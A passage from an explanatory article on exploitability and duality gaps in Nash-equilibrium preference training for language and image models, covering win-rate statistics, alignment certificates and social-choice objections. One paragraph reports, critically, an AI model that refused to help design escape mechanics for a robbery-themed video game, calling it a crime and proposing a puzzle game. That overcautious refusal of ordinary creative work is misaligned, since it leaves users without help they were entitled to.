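Nash-MD beats the reference slightly more often than magnetic preference optimization does, but its gap is nearly three times as large. Nash-MD also does better against the three weakest entries in the table, while magnetic preference optimization does better against ordinary self-play and the extragradient method, and wins 53.6% of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD.

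These differences are too small to be conclusive. Zhou and colleagues used 100 prompts with ten answers per prompt from each model and gave no confidence intervals. If all 1,000 comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near one half would be at most 3.1 percentage points. If the true win rate varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin would be about 4.8 points.

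The difference of 0.9 points against the reference is well within either margin. The gaps differ by 3.9 points, but each gap has its own error, and the margin on the difference between two independent win rates is at least 4.4 points. Using the same prompts for every model may cancel some of this error, but calculating how much would require the results for each prompt. The extragradient checkpoint from epoch 5 also has a measured gap of zero, but it won just 50.6% of comparisons with magnetic preference optimization, so its true gap within the pool could easily be 0.02.

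The table in Zhou and colleagues' paper contains no cycle, although they take the disagreement between Nash-MD and magnetic preference optimization as a sign of non-transitive preferences. The methods can be ranked so that every checkpoint beats all the checkpoints of the methods below it. From top to bottom, the order is the extragradient method, magnetic preference optimization, Nash-MD, ordinary self-play, Online IPO, the one-step version of Nash-MD, and the reference model.

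Even a cycle between models wouldn't prove a cycle between responses. Suppose a prompt has nine responses, and the judge always prefers the one with the higher number. Model X gives responses 2, 4 and 9 equally often, model Y gives 1, 6 and 8, and model Z gives 3, 5 and 7. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 5/9 of the time. Each model's gap within the pool is only 0.056, but an opponent that always gives response 9 beats X 83% of the time, so X's actual gap is 0.33.

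Choosing checkpoints by their win rate against the reference can also discard the wrong ones. If this win rate and the gap rank models differently, a discarded checkpoint may have a smaller gap than the two that were kept.

### Which papers report the gap

Several papers define the gap or the duality gap and prove theorems about it, but report other measures for large models. Tiapkin et al. and Zhou et al. plot it for small artificial games and give only win rates for language models. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* report scores on public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which compare each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline. A full table of pairwise win rates is more useful for bounding the gap because it includes several opponents.

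A theoretical bound doesn't replace the missing measurement. The guarantee for *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, as restated by Zhou and colleagues, limits the regularised duality gap after T rounds to a constant times √(log n / T), where n is the number of possible responses. For 200-token texts, log n is about 2,300, so even if the constant is one, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 230,000 rounds. The bound applies to the average of all the policies, not the final one. The guarantee also assumes that training never moves the policy too far from the reference, which Zhou and colleagues point out nobody has verified.

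*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise. It also defines the duality gap, but its main results are win rates against the original model and scores from five automatic measures.

On Parti-Prompts, a standard set of test prompts, the method wins 77% of comparisons with the original SDXL image model, averaged over the five measures. That average hides a loss under CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, where the method wins only 45.8%. With CLIP as the judge, the trained model therefore has a gap of at least 0.042, apart from sampling error.

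The unrestricted gap would be a poor way to compare these image models under any one of the measures. Each measure scores every image, and the higher-scoring image wins, so the best response to a prompt is the highest-scoring image possible. A model that almost never produces this image has a gap close to 0.5, even if its images are excellent. A gap within a pool, or a regularised gap, would distinguish the models better.

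### Is a small gap a certificate of alignment?

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes a small duality gap as "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". It defines the aligned policy as the equilibrium of a preference game, so a policy with a small gap is approximately aligned by that definition. A small gap does not show whether the definition captures what people want from an aligned model.

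The main advantage of the exploitability gap is that, unlike a benchmark score, it limits how often any opponent in the game can beat the policy. If the gap is 0.01, no alternative, including models that nobody has built yet, wins more than 51% of comparisons with the policy. This guarantee holds even when preferences are circular and no reward could represent them.

But the survey includes a KL penalty in the payoff, so its certificate bounds the regularised gap. That gap can be close to zero even when some response beats the policy almost every time, as in the earlier example with a rare winning response. The certificate also requires an upper bound on the gap, and a table of win rates gives only lower bounds. The zeros for Nash Prox and the extragradient method therefore don't certify either one.

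The survey's payoff is also an average over prompts, so a policy with a small gap can still lose badly on rare prompts. For example, a policy with a gap of 0.01 could lose every comparison with its worst-case opponent on the 2% of prompts that concern medical emergencies, and few people would call that policy approximately aligned.

A model can win comparisons without serving the user well, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows. In one test prompt, a user asks how to design realistic escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store. The model trained with the extragradient method, which had no gap within its pool, warned that such a game would be a crime and suggested designing a puzzle game instead. Zhou and colleagues cite its answers as evidence that it identifies harm and offers safe alternatives, but someone who wanted help with an ordinary video game would probably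 disagree.

### What a majority preference leaves out

Social choice theorists call the equilibrium policy a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over options that no other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons. They have studied it as a way to make collective decisions, and their arguments apply directly to a population of raters.

One argument for it is that if a policy wins at least half the time against every opponent among raters in each of two countries, the policy also does so when the raters are combined, because the combined win rate is a weighted average of the separate ones. For the same reason, the combined gap is at most the weighted average of the separate gaps.

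A policy can have a gap of zero across all raters and still have a large gap within one group. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, a policy that always gives the majority's answer has a gap of zero in the whole population and 0.5 among the minority. A policy that copied the favourite answer of a randomly chosen rater would give the minority their preferred answer 30% of the time, but it would not be an equilibrium.

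Majority comparisons also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 51% of users slightly prefer a short answer, while the other 49% find it useless and need a long one. The table gives each group's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | 51% of users | 49% of users | Average satisfaction | Gap if always given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
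| Long answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

The equilibrium policy always gives the short answer, although the long one provides more than twice the average satisfaction. A policy's distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the policy achieves, and here it is about 2.4. Distortion has no upper limit. For example, if the majority rated the short answer 0.01 and the long one 0, the votes would stay the same but the distortion would rise to 96.

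This objection applies to the votes as much as to the equilibrium. A list of who preferred which answer would look the same if the majority cared deeply and the minority hardly at all, so no method that uses only this list can distinguish the two cases. Zhou and colleagues define the preference probability as the fraction of annotators who think one response is better, which discards how strongly annotators prefer it.

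Preference probabilities can partly reflect how strong preferences are if people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If each user in the example chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the satisfaction ratings as scores, majority members pick the short answer only 52% of the time, while minority members pick the long answer 73% of the time. The long answer wins 60% of comparisons overall and becomes the equilibrium. So whether the gap reflects the strength of preferences depends on how raters behave and whether the judge reproduces their uncertainty.

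Another objection is that an equilibrium can mix in responses that some people strongly dislike. Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the possible replies are three jokes and a bland remark. Three equal-sized groups of raters rank the four replies as follows.

| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joke A | Joke B | Bland remark | Joke C |
| 2 | Joke B | Joke C | Bland remark | Joke A |
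| 3 | Joke C | Joke A | Bland remark | Joke B |

Each joke beats the bland remark two thirds of the time, and the jokes beat one another in a cycle. The only equilibrium policy picks each joke with probability one third. If every group finds its lowest-ranked joke offensive, every user has a one-in-three chance of receiving an offensive reply. The bland remark offends nobody, but a policy that always gives it has a gap of 0.17.

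Mixing is defensible in this example because a policy that always told the same joke would offend the same group every time, and two thirds of raters would prefer another joke. If the bland remark were everyone's second choice, it would beat each joke two thirds of the time, and the equilibrium policy would always give it. The equilibrium policy therefore gives a compromise response when enough people prefer that response in direct comparisons, but it doesn't give extra weight to avoiding offence.

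*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* is more cautious elsewhere. It treats conflicts between groups as a separate problem, in which the aim is to balance interests and protect minorities, and calls for fair procedures to decide which values guide a model. Its ethics statement warns against treating game-theoretic methods as complete solutions to alignment or as substitutes for human oversight. That caution applies to a small gap, which shows that no alternative in the game would win many more than half of the comparisons, but not whether the game measures the right things.

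### What a reported gap should state

A reader can interpret a gap only if the report includes the following:

- **Definition:** whether the number is the exploitability gap or the duality gap, and the value of β and the reference policy if there is a penalty.
- **Policy:** the model checkpoint, its decoding settings and its maximum response length.
- **Prompts:** where they came from, how many there were, and how the gap varies between important types of prompt.
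- **Judge:** which judge supplied the preferences, whether it was also used in training, and how ties and order effects were handled. If the judge is a group of people, the gaps within its main subgroups should appear too.
- **Opponents:** the models in the pool or the search method and its budget, and whether the opponent could change from prompt to prompt.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval that treats prompts as the independent observations, from comparisons that played no part in choosing the opponent.
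- **Direction:** whether the number is an exact value, a lower bound or an upper bound.
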